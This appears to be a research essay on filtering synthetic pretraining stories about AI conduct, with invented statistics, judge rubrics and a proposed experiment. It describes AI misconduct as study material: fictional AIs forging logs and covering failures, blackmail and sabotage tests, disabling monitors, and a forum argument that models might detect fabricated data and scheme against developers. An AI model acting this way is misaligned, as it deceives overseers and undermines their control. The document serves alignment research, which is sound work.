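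Supporters of the lenient screen can reply that some reasons become clear only through consequences, and that a story in which a child falls ill is more vivid than one in which an AI only imagines it. But the consequences can follow from someone else's act, and nothing in Anthropic's comparison suggests that the culprit has to be an AI. For example, a human technician can forge the log, a clinic can receive spoiled vaccines, and the AI can trace the cause. A strict screen for AI misconduct keeps this plot, although human helpers who do harm carry the risk that *Story Imprinting* found.

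### Whether a model would believe the stories

The remaining argument is that a model more capable than those in most of these experiments might notice that a language model wrote the stories and that the AIs in them are always good. It might then give the stories little weight or, worse, conclude that its developers had tried to manipulate it.

The LessWrong forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* develops the worse case, in an argument it describes as speculative. It argues that a capable model should be able to tell that the synthetic documents are fabricated, because language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why, and nothing else in the training data refers to these documents. The post cites an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models learned to give more weight to higher-quality documents, as a sign that fabricated documents might also affect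 a model differently from real ones. The settled character that post-training later gives the model has to fit what the model can infer about its history, including that its creators mistrusted it and altered its picture of the world. A familiar character from fiction that fits this history is the child whose parents hide the outside world, and who discovers the deception and rebels. A model that adopted this character would be inclined to scheme against its developers.

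A commenter replies that no experiment supports this and that the reasoning is shaky. If a model could resent its training, the commenter expects more resentment from one that starts without a good character and that developers later force to behave well than from one that starts with good expectations. The commenter also cites Slocum and colleagues, who found that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to whether a model absorbed its contents. Developers also don't need to deceive the model, because they can tell it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The commenter doubts that this would make the stories less effective.

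The post's author welcomes the suggestion and admits the evidence is weak, but maintains the argument. Slocum and colleagues also found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and that the model represented them differently from things it really knew. A larger model with a more coherent picture of the world might treat more of its synthetic documents this way. The author also cautions that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. That caution matters less for a set of stories like Anthropic's, which has 14 or 30 million tokens.

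Another commenter questions whether a model could ever draw the conclusion. It would have to understand its own situation during pretraining, or later remember the documents in enough detail to reason about them. By then it would have trained on synthetic text for many purposes and would have little reason to single out the stories about good AIs. The commenter adds that there is no natural standard for what training data should contain, because developers always select it according to availability, quality and cost. The author answers that documents about well-behaved AIs interfere with a model's beliefs about the world, unlike synthetic mathematics problems.

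That answer applies better to invented news reports than to stories. A fabricated report that an AI behaved well is a false claim about the world, whereas plain fiction isn't. Kutasov and colleagues describe their stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution as clearly fictional. Developers can remove most of the remaining risk of deception by labelling the stories honestly, whichever screen they use.

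The argument also has little bearing on committed misconduct in particular. A model that can recognize synthetic stories will recognize them whether or not they contain a villain. Stories that pass a lenient screen have a suspicious pattern of their own, because somebody always notices the misconduct or regrets it. If the stories are recognizable because they are uniform, a few stories about punished forgery will not hide that. The model will also have read about many misbehaving AIs on the web, so it has not had the sheltered training that the post describes.

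Credibility does give a reason to include conflict. An AI that plans deliveries well may be honest, or it may behave well only because it has nothing to gain from doing otherwise. A story can distinguish the two by giving the AI a chance to do wrong undetected. In terms of odds:

odds of honesty after the refusal = odds before × P(refusal if honest) / P(refusal if pretending)

Suppose an honest AI always refuses to overwrite a log that nobody is watching, and an AI that only pretends to be honest refuses one time in five. A single refusal then multiplies the odds that the character is honest by five. A story about an ordinary day of deliveries leaves the odds unchanged, because both kinds of AI would behave the same way. If a model forms its expectations of AI characters from such evidence, it might learn less about honesty from a thousand stories without temptation than from a few dozen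 in which the AI could easily have lied.

### What requires an actual misdeed

The needs for reasons and for credibility therefore both support keeping conflict in the stories. Only the argument from recognition gives some support to keeping misconduct that an AI actually commits, and only in two kinds of plot, where the lesson begins after the misconduct.

In some stories, an AI discovers that another AI has done wrong, as when a billing AI finds that a refrigeration AI has forged records. A human can replace the refrigeration AI if the story is meant to teach a model to compare records and report what it finds, but that version can't teach the model how to treat another AI. A model that readily reports a dishonest technician might still cover for another AI, especially a copy of itself. A story in which the refrigeration AI asks the billing AI to hide a failure and the billing AI refuses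 would fill part of this gap. But asking it to deceive the manager may itself count as attempted misconduct, and a strict screen would then delete that story too.

Stories without wrongdoing may not teach a model what to do after it has deceived somebody. Stories about honest mistakes show an AI admitting an error, but that is easier than confessing a lie. If a strict screen removes all wrongdoing, no story shows an AI that stops halfway through a deception, tells a manager and restores the data it changed. Kutasov and colleagues believe that models fall back on expectations from pretraining in situations that safety training has not covered. If so, an assistant that has misled a user earlier in a conversation might protect the lie, as a fictional villain would.

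No experiment has tested whether stories of exposure or confession improve behaviour in these situations, and both plots still train the model to expect the original misdeed. A writer can reduce this effect by opening the story after the misdeed. The billing AI can find a log that another system falsified months ago, or the story can open with the refrigeration AI on the phone with the manager, having already forged a reading. The model still reads that a forgery happened, which may influence what it expects of AIs, but it doesn't read the steps leading from a failed compressor to the decision to forge.

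## How a stricter screen changes the plots that remain

A screen removes some plots more often than others, so it changes the mix of plots as well as the number of stories. A developer might adopt a strict screen to remove stories about forged logs and end up with a set mostly about planning deliveries. Kutasov and colleagues publish no plot counts for Anthropic's stories, before or after filtering, so this section uses an invented example to show how this can happen.

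### Ten thousand stories

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 stories using the six plots from the vaccine warehouse, and the judge makes some mistakes under either rule. The removal rates in the table are made up.

| Plot | Before screening | Lenient screen removes | Lenient screen leaves | Strict screen removes | Strict screen leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday help | 4,000 (40%) | 0% | 4,000 (43%) | 2% | 3,920 (71%) |
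| Refused temptation | 2,500 (25%) | 1% | 2,475 (26%) | 40% | 1,500 (27%) |
| Another AI exposed | 1,500 (15%) | 5% | 1,425 (15%) | 95% | 75 (1.4%) |
| Own slip repaired | 1,000 (10%) | 5% | 950 (10%) | 95% | 50 (0.9%) |
| Crime punished | 500 (5%) | 10% | 450 (5%) | 99% | 5 (0.1%) |
| Misconduct unremarked | 500 (5%) | 90% | 50 (0.5%) | 99% | 5 (0.1%) |
| All stories | 10,000 | | 9,350 | | 5,555 |

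The lenient screen removes most of the unremarked misconduct but otherwise hardly changes the mix of plots. The three plots with condemned misconduct make up 30% of the stories both before and after it. Under the strict screen, they fall to 2%, while everyday help rises from 40% to 71%. The strict screen removes 45 more stories of unremarked misconduct than the lenient one, but it also removes 3,750 other stories that the lenient screen keeps, including 1,055 in which no AI does anything wrong.

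A plot's new share depends on how its survival compares with the average:

share after = share before × (fraction of that plot kept ÷ fraction of all stories kept)

The strict screen keeps 60% of refused temptations and 55.55% of all stories, so their share of the stories rises slightly, from 25% to 27%, even though the judge has wrongly deleted 1,000 of them. A developer who looked only at that share would miss the loss. The loss is visible in the ratio of the two permitted plots, which falls from 63 to 38 refusals for every 100 stories of everyday help.

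The rule itself causes most of the growth in everyday help's share. A strict judge that made no mistakes would leave 4,000 stories of everyday help and 2,500 refusals, making everyday help 62% of the total. The judge's mistakes, mainly deleting refusals, raise that share to 71%. If the judge wrongly removed 10% of refusals instead of 40%, everyday help would stay at 62% and refusals would make up 36%.

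In the example, an AI has a chance to do wrong in 6,000 of the original stories and does so in 3,500 of them, or 58%. The lenient screen lowers this share only to 54%, while the strict screen lowers it to 8%. If these stories all had similar openings, a model that fitted the lenient set well would still give misconduct a probability of about 54%.

### What filters do to a mix of text

Researchers have measured such shifts in web text, though not in stories about AI. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages by topic and format, then examined what two widely used quality filters kept. One filter scores pages for educational value, and the other for resemblance to a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Creative writing made up 1.9% of the original text, 1.3% of what the educational filter kept and 5.4% of what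 the other kept, although neither filter was meant to control the amount of fiction.

The researchers also tested how much of each filter's benefit came from changing the mix of topics and formats alone. They kept the proportions each filter had produced but chose pages at random within each category. In models of about a billion parameters, this reproduced 84% of the educational filter's average gain on nine tests, but only 35% of the other filter's. Some filters apparently work mainly by changing the mix and others mainly by choosing among similar pages, so a developer who screens stories should look for both effects.

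A filter that keeps very little text can drastically change the mix of what remains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a standard dataset, keeps 2.1% of the original text. At that rate, a category of text doubles its share if the filter keeps 4.2% of it. The paper also describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, which is a reason not to delete borderline stories merely for being badly written, but has no bearing on whether a model resists learning from misconduct.

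### Why a judge might reject a refusal

In the example, the strict judge deletes 40% of the stories in which an AI refuses a temptation, even though no AI in them does anything wrong. A story about refusing to forge a log has to mention forgery, and a filter can react to the mention.

An early, crude example of a screen was the word list used to clean C4, a public collection of web text. The filter deleted any page containing a word on the list, which had originally been used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while other groups were about medicine, law or politics. Although nobody had intended to filter by dialect, the filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned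 English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

A language model can take the whole sentence into account but may still confuse an objection with what it objects to. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short texts that either made a hateful or false claim or repeated one to rebut it. When asked to tell the two kinds of text apart, GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation. When asked whether a text was hateful or misinformation, it wrongly flagged about 9% and 10% of the rebuttals, respectively. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

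A current model would probably do better than GPT-4 did, and a story gives a judge more context than a short post. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how a judge of stories would perform, and 40% may well be too pessimistic. But a lenient judge would make the same mistake if it deleted the story of the falsified log because the billing AI describes the forgery to the manager.

Refused temptations are harder still to screen, because the AI describes the wrong act as something it could do itself. A better refusal may need to discuss the act at greater length. Kutasov and colleagues print a refusal written without added instructions, in which staff suggest that an AI responsible for boat repairs sabotage a rival system. The AI reasons mostly about the safety of the boats and dismisses sabotage in a sentence. The refusal to alter performance figures, which comes from the more effective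 set, also discusses falsification and the penalty for it, so it contains more words that a judge might flag. A judge that reacts to such words could delete the most instructive refusals and keep those in which the AI is barely tempted.

Judges can also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) argues that classifiers for finding educational pages partly select for a style like Wikipedia's. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers can rely on irrelevant features even when trained on exactly the kind of text researchers want. It also argues that such filters help by removing bad text, and that the text they keep does not particularly resemble the good examples. A screened set of stories could likewise contain almost no misconduct and still differ from the set its developer wanted.

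### Generated stories are already alike

The stories may have little variety even before a judge reads them. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with short stories people had written for them, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. They then compared the stories in threes, asking which of two had a plot closer to that of the third. An automatic method made most of the comparisons. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

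For most of the models, a candidate from the same model as the reference was the closer one in 80% to 90% of comparisons. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate was closer only 30.8% of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. The researchers suggest that the largest models write something like an average human story.

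Other studies have found this sameness in different ways. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot elements from one model's story often reappeared when that model or another continued the same opening, while elements of human stories rarely did. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that models writing Chinese fiction repeat conventional plot templates, while human writers use a wider range of events even within a familiar plot.

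*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that generated stories are often structurally flat, with more positive emotion and less excitement than human stories. A strict screen that favours everyday help would push them further in that direction. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Russell and colleagues showing that AI stories tend to have tidy, single-threaded plots and to explain their themes too much. Such explanation could be useful in stories that condemn misconduct, because a judge is less likely to overlook a condemnation that the narrator spells out.

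If the stories are this similar, 3,920 stories of everyday help may contain far fewer than 3,920 plots. Asking for variety may not help much. In one test, Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they mostly still resembled each other more than other models' stories, and all the models' stories remained far from the human ones.

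The test suggests that having Claude draft several documents of one subtype together, as Anthropic sometimes does, would not change the plots much either. However, the test compared only stories written for the same prompt, so it does not measure how much variety Anthropic gains from its many subtypes.

### Replacing the rejected stories

The strict screen leaves 5,555 stories in the example. If the developer needs 10,000, it can run the same generator until enough stories pass, which takes about 18,000 drafts. The final set then has the same proportions as the original 5,555, with about 7,060 stories of everyday help, 2,700 refusals and 230 stories in which misconduct is condemned. Duplicating the 5,555 stories would also keep these proportions but would add no new stories.

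Using the stories that pass the screen as models for new ones would shift the mix further. If the generator reproduced their proportions exactly and the judge screened the new drafts at the same rates as before, refusals would fall from 27% to 19% after the second round and 13% after the third. Everyday help would rise to 81% and then 87%. This would happen even though the strict rule permits refusals and nobody decided to have fewer of them. These rates are invented, and a real generator's mix might shift faster or slower.

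With 44% of drafts failing, a developer may also change the generator, either by dropping the document subtypes that fail most often or by telling it what the judge tends to reject. The easiest way to pass is to leave out temptation, since a generator that wrote only about everyday help would pass 98% of the time. The filter would then remove almost nothing, and a developer watching only the rejection rate would think the problem had been solved. A reviser that edits out misconduct adds to this shift away from temptation.

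The loss of conflict is a prediction from these incentives, not a finding about story pipelines. Post-training offers a partial parallel, because it also adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. *Narrative Flattening* links post-training to a loss of variety in theme, emotion and style. Thennal D K and Hatzel included three versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, from successive stages of post-training. The first version, trained only on example conversations, repeated itself less than any other model in the study. It was also the only one of the three that became noticeably more varied when the researchers made its choice of words more random. The second version was also trained on preferred answers, and the third had both that training and reinforcement learning. Rewarding a generator for passing a judge might narrow its stories in a similar way, depending on which stories the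 judge accepts.

### Quotas by plot type

A developer can prevent much of this by deciding how many stories of each plot it wants and screening each plot separately. Wettig and colleagues did something similar with web pages, setting an amount of text for each category and then using a quality filter to choose the best pages within it. Compared with filtering alone, this raised the average score on nine tests from 54.2% to 56.2% with an educational filter and from 55.1% to 56.1% with a second filter. With no filter and no change to the mix, the average was 51.6%.

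They trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two of the tests, rather than trying to preserve the original proportions. The experiment supports choosing the proportions deliberately, but it gives no reason to think that the generator's first mix was right or to prefer a particular number of stories about refused temptation. A developer could try several mixes on small models, but the differences might not show up, because fiction had little effect even on models of 6.9 billion parameters in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

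To fill a quota, the developer replaces rejected stories with new ones of the same plot:

new drafts needed = stories missing ÷ fraction of that plot kept

In the example, the strict screen keeps 60% of refusals, so replacing the 1,000 it wrongly removed takes about 1,667 new drafts. Replacing the 80 missing stories of everyday help takes about 82. The set then has 4,000 stories of everyday help and 2,500 refusals, the same numbers that a perfect strict judge would have kept.

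A quota cannot restore the stories in which another AI is exposed, because the strict screen forbids that plot. Replacing the 1,425 missing stories would take 28,500 drafts under this screen, and every story that passed would be one the judge had approved by mistake. A developer who wants these stories has to change the rule for that plot.

A developer could also use quotas to set a policy between the two screens. Under the lenient screen, it could ask for 4,500 stories of everyday help, 5,000 refusals and 500 stories in which an AI exposes another's misconduct or repairs its own. Misconduct would then occur in about 9% of the stories where an AI has a chance to do wrong, close to the 8% left by the strict screen. No experiment has tested such a mix, but it would reduce the main risk of the lenient screen while keeping the plots that only that screen allows.

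A developer can meet a quota with poor stories. In all 2,500 refusals, the AI might dismiss the idea in a sentence, or the stories might all be variations on a single plot. The developer can divide the quota further, for example by how strong the temptation is and whether the AI explains its decision, and give each draft a different premise. Silverbook's method of borrowing plots from existing fiction can supply premises. Reading some of the rejected refusals alongside the accepted ones also helps, because the counts don't show differences within a plot.

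The developer should count the plots in the original plan, and again after drafting, rewriting and filtering. Counting only before and after the filter would miss slips that the reviser had already turned into everyday help. A language model can label the plots, preferably with a prompt that does not mention the screen, so that the labels do not repeat the judge's errors. Small changes in the counts may be noise. When Wettig and colleagues changed the order of the categories and examples, the large model they used to label web pages gave the same answer only 97% to 98% of the time, even on pages it had classified confidently.

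For each plot, the developer should record both the fraction of drafts kept and the plot's share of the final set, because the share alone hid the loss of 1,000 refusals. Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone who filters a web collection also describe what the filters removed. This is easier with synthetic stories, because the developer can save every rejected draft along with its intended plot. If the screen keeps only 60% of the drafts for a plot that the rule permits, the developer should correct the judge before generating more. Otherwise, the replacements will be the refusals that the judge is least likely to reject.

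## Running the screen and testing its effect

The judge should describe what happens in each story before deciding whether to keep or remove it. To correct the judge, a developer needs to know which stories it gets wrong and why, and a verdict alone doesn't explain a mistake.

### A rubric for the judge

The prompt should ask the judge to identify the act, then the actor and the condemnation, with passages copied from the story, and only then to give a verdict. If the verdict came first, the judge couldn't base it on the evidence it writes out afterward. The table gives sample questions, with the answers a good judge would give for the story of the falsified log. The quotations are invented.

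| Question | Answer for the falsified log |
|---|---|
| 1. What does an AI do, or try to do, that the standard of conduct forbids? Leave out honest mistakes and acts that an AI only considers or refuses. | It overwrites a temperature log to hide a failure |
| 2. Copy the sentence in which this happens. | "By four o'clock the log described a perfectly cold night." |
| 3. Who does it: the developer's model, another real model or an invented AI? Does this character advise or help people in conversation? | An invented AI that controls machinery and advises nobody |
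| 4. Who treats the act as wrong: the narrator, a character, the outcome or nobody? Copy the passage. | The billing AI, the manager and the outcome: "She took it off the compressors that afternoon." |
| 5. Does the first sign of disapproval come before the act or after it? | After |
| 6. Does the narrator or anyone else admire, excuse or reward the act? Copy the passage. | Nobody does |
| 7. What is the verdict under each screen? | Strict: remove. Lenient: keep |

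If a story contains several forbidden acts, the judge should answer questions 2 to 6 for each one. Otherwise, the judge could note that a forgery is punished but miss a later lie that no one remarks on. A lenient screen should catch that lie.

A simple program can search the story for the copied passages and ask the judge again if one is missing. It can also work out the verdict from the earlier answers. When its verdict differs from the judge's, a person should read the story.

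The prompt also needs the standard of conduct and a few borderline cases, such as the locked log file and the refusal that discusses forgery at length. Before a large run, the developer can test the judge on altered copies of one story to check that its answers change with the plot. If the billing AI stays silent, the answer to question 4 should change to "nobody". If the refrigeration AI wakes the manager instead of touching the log, the judge should find no misconduct under question 1.

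### Checking the judge against human readers

Suppose people read 2,000 stories and find 100 that a lenient screen should remove, the same 5% as in the earlier example. The judge flags 90 of these, but it also flags 95 of the 1,900 stories that the screen should keep.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad stories | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound stories | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| All stories | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

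The judge correctly classifies 90% of the bad stories and 95% of the sound ones, yet 51% of the stories it removes are sound. There are 19 sound stories for every bad one, so a 5% error rate on sound stories produces slightly more wrong removals than correct ones. If 700 of the 2,000 stories were bad, as they would be under the strict screen in the earlier example, the same error rates would give 630 correct removals and 65 wrong ones.

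Overall agreement with human readers is a poor measure here. The judge agrees with them on 1,895 of 2,000 stories (94.75%), but a judge that passed every story would agree on 1,900 (95%). The developer needs separate error rates for bad and sound stories.

Recent model judges agree with people fairly well. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, compared two judges with the majority view of three human annotators. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 90.8% of the responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, where the annotators also agreed least with one another. Stories that excuse misconduct through tone alone may be similarly hard to judge.

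Claude Opus 4.7 also failed to return a usable verdict for about 4.5% of all responses. At that rate, about 90 of 2,000 stories would have no verdict. A pipeline should send these stories back to a judge or to a person, because passing them by default would let unscreened stories through.

#### Correcting the count

Because the judge makes both kinds of mistake, the share of stories it flags differs from the share that are bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction from statistics to this problem. In the terms of the example, with C for the fraction of bad stories the judge catches and S for the fraction of sound stories it passes:

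true share of bad stories = (share flagged + S − 1) ÷ (C + S − 1)

The judge flagged 185 of 2,000 stories, or 9.25%. The formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 5%, which is correct. If the judge flagged 15% of a new batch, the estimate would be about 12%.

This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they can differ between kinds of story. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the general point that uneven judge performance can bias an evaluation, and offers a version of its method that treats groups of items separately. The natural way to group stories is by plot. Under the earlier proportions, the 2,000 stories would include 300 in which one AI exposes another. If all 95 false alarms were in that group, the screen would remove nearly a third of those stories, while its overall error rate on sound stories would still be 5%.

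The number of stories people must label depends on what the developer wants to know. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge correctly identifies 90% of one kind of item and 70% of the other, and assigns 30% of a very large set to the first kind. About 200 labelled items, split equally between the two kinds, then narrow the true share to a range of ten percentage points. An uneven split can do better. In the example with 2,000 stories, the best split under their variance formula is about 14 sound stories for every bad one.

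A random sample of 200 stories is good for estimating the share of bad stories, but it would contain only about ten of them, too few to estimate well how many the judge misses. If the judge caught nine of the ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. If it caught 90 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 83% and 94%. A developer can collect bad stories faster by asking the generator for them, but these may be more blatant than those that arise by accident, so the test should include both.

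#### Mistakes by the human readers

The human labels need checking too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates, when measured against fallible labels, show how often it agrees with the labeller, not how often it is right. The difference can be large when bad stories are rare. Suppose the readers recognize all 100 bad stories but also mislabel 38 of the sound ones (2%) as bad. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it flags about two of those 38. It then seems to have caught 92 of 138 bad stories, or 67%, when it really caught 90%.

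*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgment is not a reliable gold standard, partly because annotators have biases. But people still have to decide what a screen's rule means. Two people can label each story separately and settle their disagreements by going back to the text. They should also reread some stories on which they and the LLM judge agreed. If they reread only the disputed ones, their changes will tend to make the judge look more accurate than it is.

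#### Second opinions

An AI judge can label the same text differently on a second run. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran a GPT-5.4-mini judge twice on the same 200 responses, with its randomness set to the minimum, and 6% of its labels for stereotyping changed. Most of the changes were in long texts close to the threshold. A developer can run the judge twice and have a person read the stories whose labels differ.

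A second judge is more likely to make different mistakes if it comes from another company. *Story Imprinting* removed a spreadsheet story if either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected. If two judges had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, this rule would catch 99 of the 100 bad stories but also remove 185 sound ones. Requiring both to object would remove only about five sound stories but catch only 81 bad ones. Real judges share some weaknesses, so a second judge would help less than these figures suggest.

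Having people check the flagged stories takes little work, since there are only 185, and about half can be kept. Finding the ten missed stories is much harder, because reading 185 of the passed stories would turn up only about one. Those ten make up 0.55% of the remaining stories, which could still be harmful, since 1.7% was enough to produce sabotage in *Story Imprinting*. However, the stories in that study all showed the same pattern, and ten accidental misses probably would not.

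### What to do with a flagged story

Dropping a flagged story is the simplest option and the only one that can't leave traces of the original plot. But it removes some plots more than others, as the earlier example showed, and a developer who doesn't check the flagged stories first also loses the 95 sound ones. Generating a replacement from the same outline solves part of the problem.

Another option is to rewrite the misdeed as a temptation the AI refuses. The compressor still fails and the AI could still edit the log, but it calls the manager instead. This keeps the conflict and passes both screens. But the rewriter may use the same solution everywhere, so that in story after story the AI reaches for the log, thinks of a sick child, feels ashamed and confesses to a grateful human. A model trained on hundreds of these scenes may learn the scene without learning much about honesty, and may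 also come to expect gratitude.

Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem with invented users who kept introducing themselves by name. They told the reviewing model which patterns had become too common and asked it to avoid them. A developer can do the same with endings, and should ask for some in which the manager is annoyed or the AI is worse off for being honest. The rewriter should also start from the outline instead of changing only the ending, because otherwise the story can open with a sly, boastful machine that later becomes honest for no reason.

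A developer who uses a lenient screen can keep the misdeed and move the condemnation earlier. The method in *Story Imprinting* suits this because the researchers generated the dialogue first and added the narration separately, so they could change the narration without changing the dialogue. In the vaccine story, the narration could describe the refrigeration AI's habit of hiding small faults at some point before the compressor fails. Too much early condemnation makes the story preachy. Putting the early condemnation in the culprit's own thoughts is worse, because the story then shows an AI that knows an act is wrong and does it anyway.

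Finally, the writer can attribute the misconduct to an invented AI. This makes sense when the original story blames the developer's own model or another real one, and it would satisfy a consistency test like the one Khursheed and colleagues used for ChatGPT. The writer has to change the culprit's role and manner as well as its name, because assistants in *Story Imprinting* picked up habits even from human characters if those characters were helpful and polite. But if every culprit becomes a cold machine with an ominous name, a model trained on the set will learn that misconduct is easy to recognize by its style.

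Every edited story should go back to a judge that has not seen the edit instructions. When misconduct in a story goes unremarked, the best default is probably to drop the story and generate a new one. Rewriting is more useful for a plot that the generator rarely produces well.

### An experiment with four arms

Testing whether a screening rule helps requires training models on stories that differ only in the disputed material, because even a perfect judge only enforces the rule. Four groups of models, or arms, would be enough for the main question.

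Suppose each of the three arms with stories trains on 10,000 of them, averaging 2,500 tokens, or 25 million tokens per arm. These arms share 7,000 stories, 4,500 about everyday help and 2,500 about refused temptation, and differ only in the remaining 3,000.

| Arm | Shared text | The part that varies | Stories in which an AI could do wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No stories | 17.5 million tokens of ordinary text | 7.5 million tokens of ordinary text | None |
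| B. Everyday help | 7,000 stories | 3,000 stories of everyday help | 2,500 |
| C. Refused temptation | 7,000 stories | 3,000 stories in which an AI refuses to do wrong | 5,500 |
| D. Condemned misconduct | 7,000 stories | 3,000 stories in which an AI does wrong and the story condemns it | 5,500 |

The writer should produce the stories that vary between arms in sets of three, each from one outline with the same setting and characters. In the warehouse story, the compressor runs all night in arm B and fails in arms C and D. The AI wakes the manager in arm C, and in arm D it falsifies the log and is caught. Tice and colleagues matched their good-AI and bad-AI documents in a similar way. The three versions should be about equally long, and a little ordinary text can make up any remaining difference in tokens. People should check the stories in arm D, since a few that excuse the misconduct would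 make the result harder to interpret.

Arm A receives ordinary text so that it trains for as long as the others. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a control like this, trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated documents. The researchers also mixed their synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, and a developer could do this in all four arms.

#### Why the third arm matters

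Comparing arm A with the others shows whether the stories help, but not which feature helps. Stories can change a model in ways their writers did not plan. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, characters argued either for helping people alive today or for protecting future generations. In the baseline set, the researchers randomly assigned characters on both sides to elite and other universities. GPT-4.1 chose a future-focused charity 16.3% of the time before training on this set and 69.2% afterwards. In another example, the bad-AI documents improved some scores at OpenAI.

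Arm B removes misconduct and arm D keeps it, but arm D also contains more conflict, so comparing only these two arms would not separate the two effects. Suppose, for illustration, that models in arm B misbehave in 15% of tests, those in arm C in 10% and those in arm D in 12%. A researcher with only B and D would conclude that keeping misconduct reduced misbehaviour by three points. Including arm C would show that the added conflict reduced misbehaviour by five points and the misconduct raised it by two.

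Arms C and D have the same number of stories in which an AI has the chance to do wrong. They differ in whether the AI does wrong and in what follows, so this is the comparison that matters for choosing a screen. It measures the combined effect of the misconduct and its condemnation. Separating the two effects would require a fifth arm in which the AI does wrong and nobody objects. A laboratory could train a model on that arm for research without releasing it.

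### What to measure

The tests should cover both what a model does and what it recognizes, because the two can differ. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes models that assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. The researchers trained one model on documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured saving money over the charter. The model trained on this set followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet it did about as well as the first on questions about the charter and stated about the same preference for rules over profit.

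#### Conduct

Tests of conduct should give the model a task, tools and a chance to cheat in private. If the stories are about warehouses and logs, the tests could use different situations, where the model could hide a failed software test, conceal a conflict of interest in a purchase recommendation or disable a monitor that slows down a job. Tests that resemble the training material can be misleading. After training on scenarios like the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

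In another experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, models learned the rules of an invented programming language, then got better at coding problems by finding ways around those rules. At first, the improvement seemed to show that they were applying rules they had read about but never practised. An honest result in a test of conduct can be misleading in a similar way, since a model may leave a record intact because it never noticed that it could change it. The scorer should record whether the model noticed the opportunity, and whether it mentioned being tested.

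#### Recognition

To test recognition, the evaluation can have the model review the work of others. Half the files might contain a falsified record and half an innocent error. The scorer should count false accusations as well as correct ones, since a model that accuses everyone will identify every forger. The forger should be a person in half of the falsified files and another AI in the other half, to test whether a model that reports people for falsifying records also reports AIs for it.

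In a further test, the researcher should supply a conversation in which the model has apparently misled a user, then measure whether the model admits it. The main reason for keeping misconduct that an AI actually commits is that it allows stories of exposure and confession. If arm D does no better than arm C on these two tests, the lenient screen loses most of its advantage.

#### When to test and who should score

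The researchers should give every model the same post-training and test each one before and after. The kind of post-training matters. In the shipping experiments, the charter documents had a much weaker effect when supervised examples were replaced with reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers could also repeat the four-arm experiment with a small proportion of post-training examples that reward misconduct, to see whether either kind of story makes a model harder to corrupt.

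The model that screened the stories should not be the only one to score the tests. Khursheed and colleagues used Claude models to generate their data, judge answers during training and score most of the results, so they repeated the main comparisons with other judges. Their conclusions held. Reading some transcripts also helps. In *Story Imprinting*, Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to rude users even without training on the sabotage stories. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that the assistant had treated the user's insult as a rejection of its safe advice and was trying to please the user.

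### How many tests and training runs

The researchers should name the main comparison, between arms C and D, before they see any results. Suppose they want to be able to tell a misbehaviour rate of 15% from one of 10%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The standard formula for the number of test cases in each arm is:

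n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.10, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases per arm.

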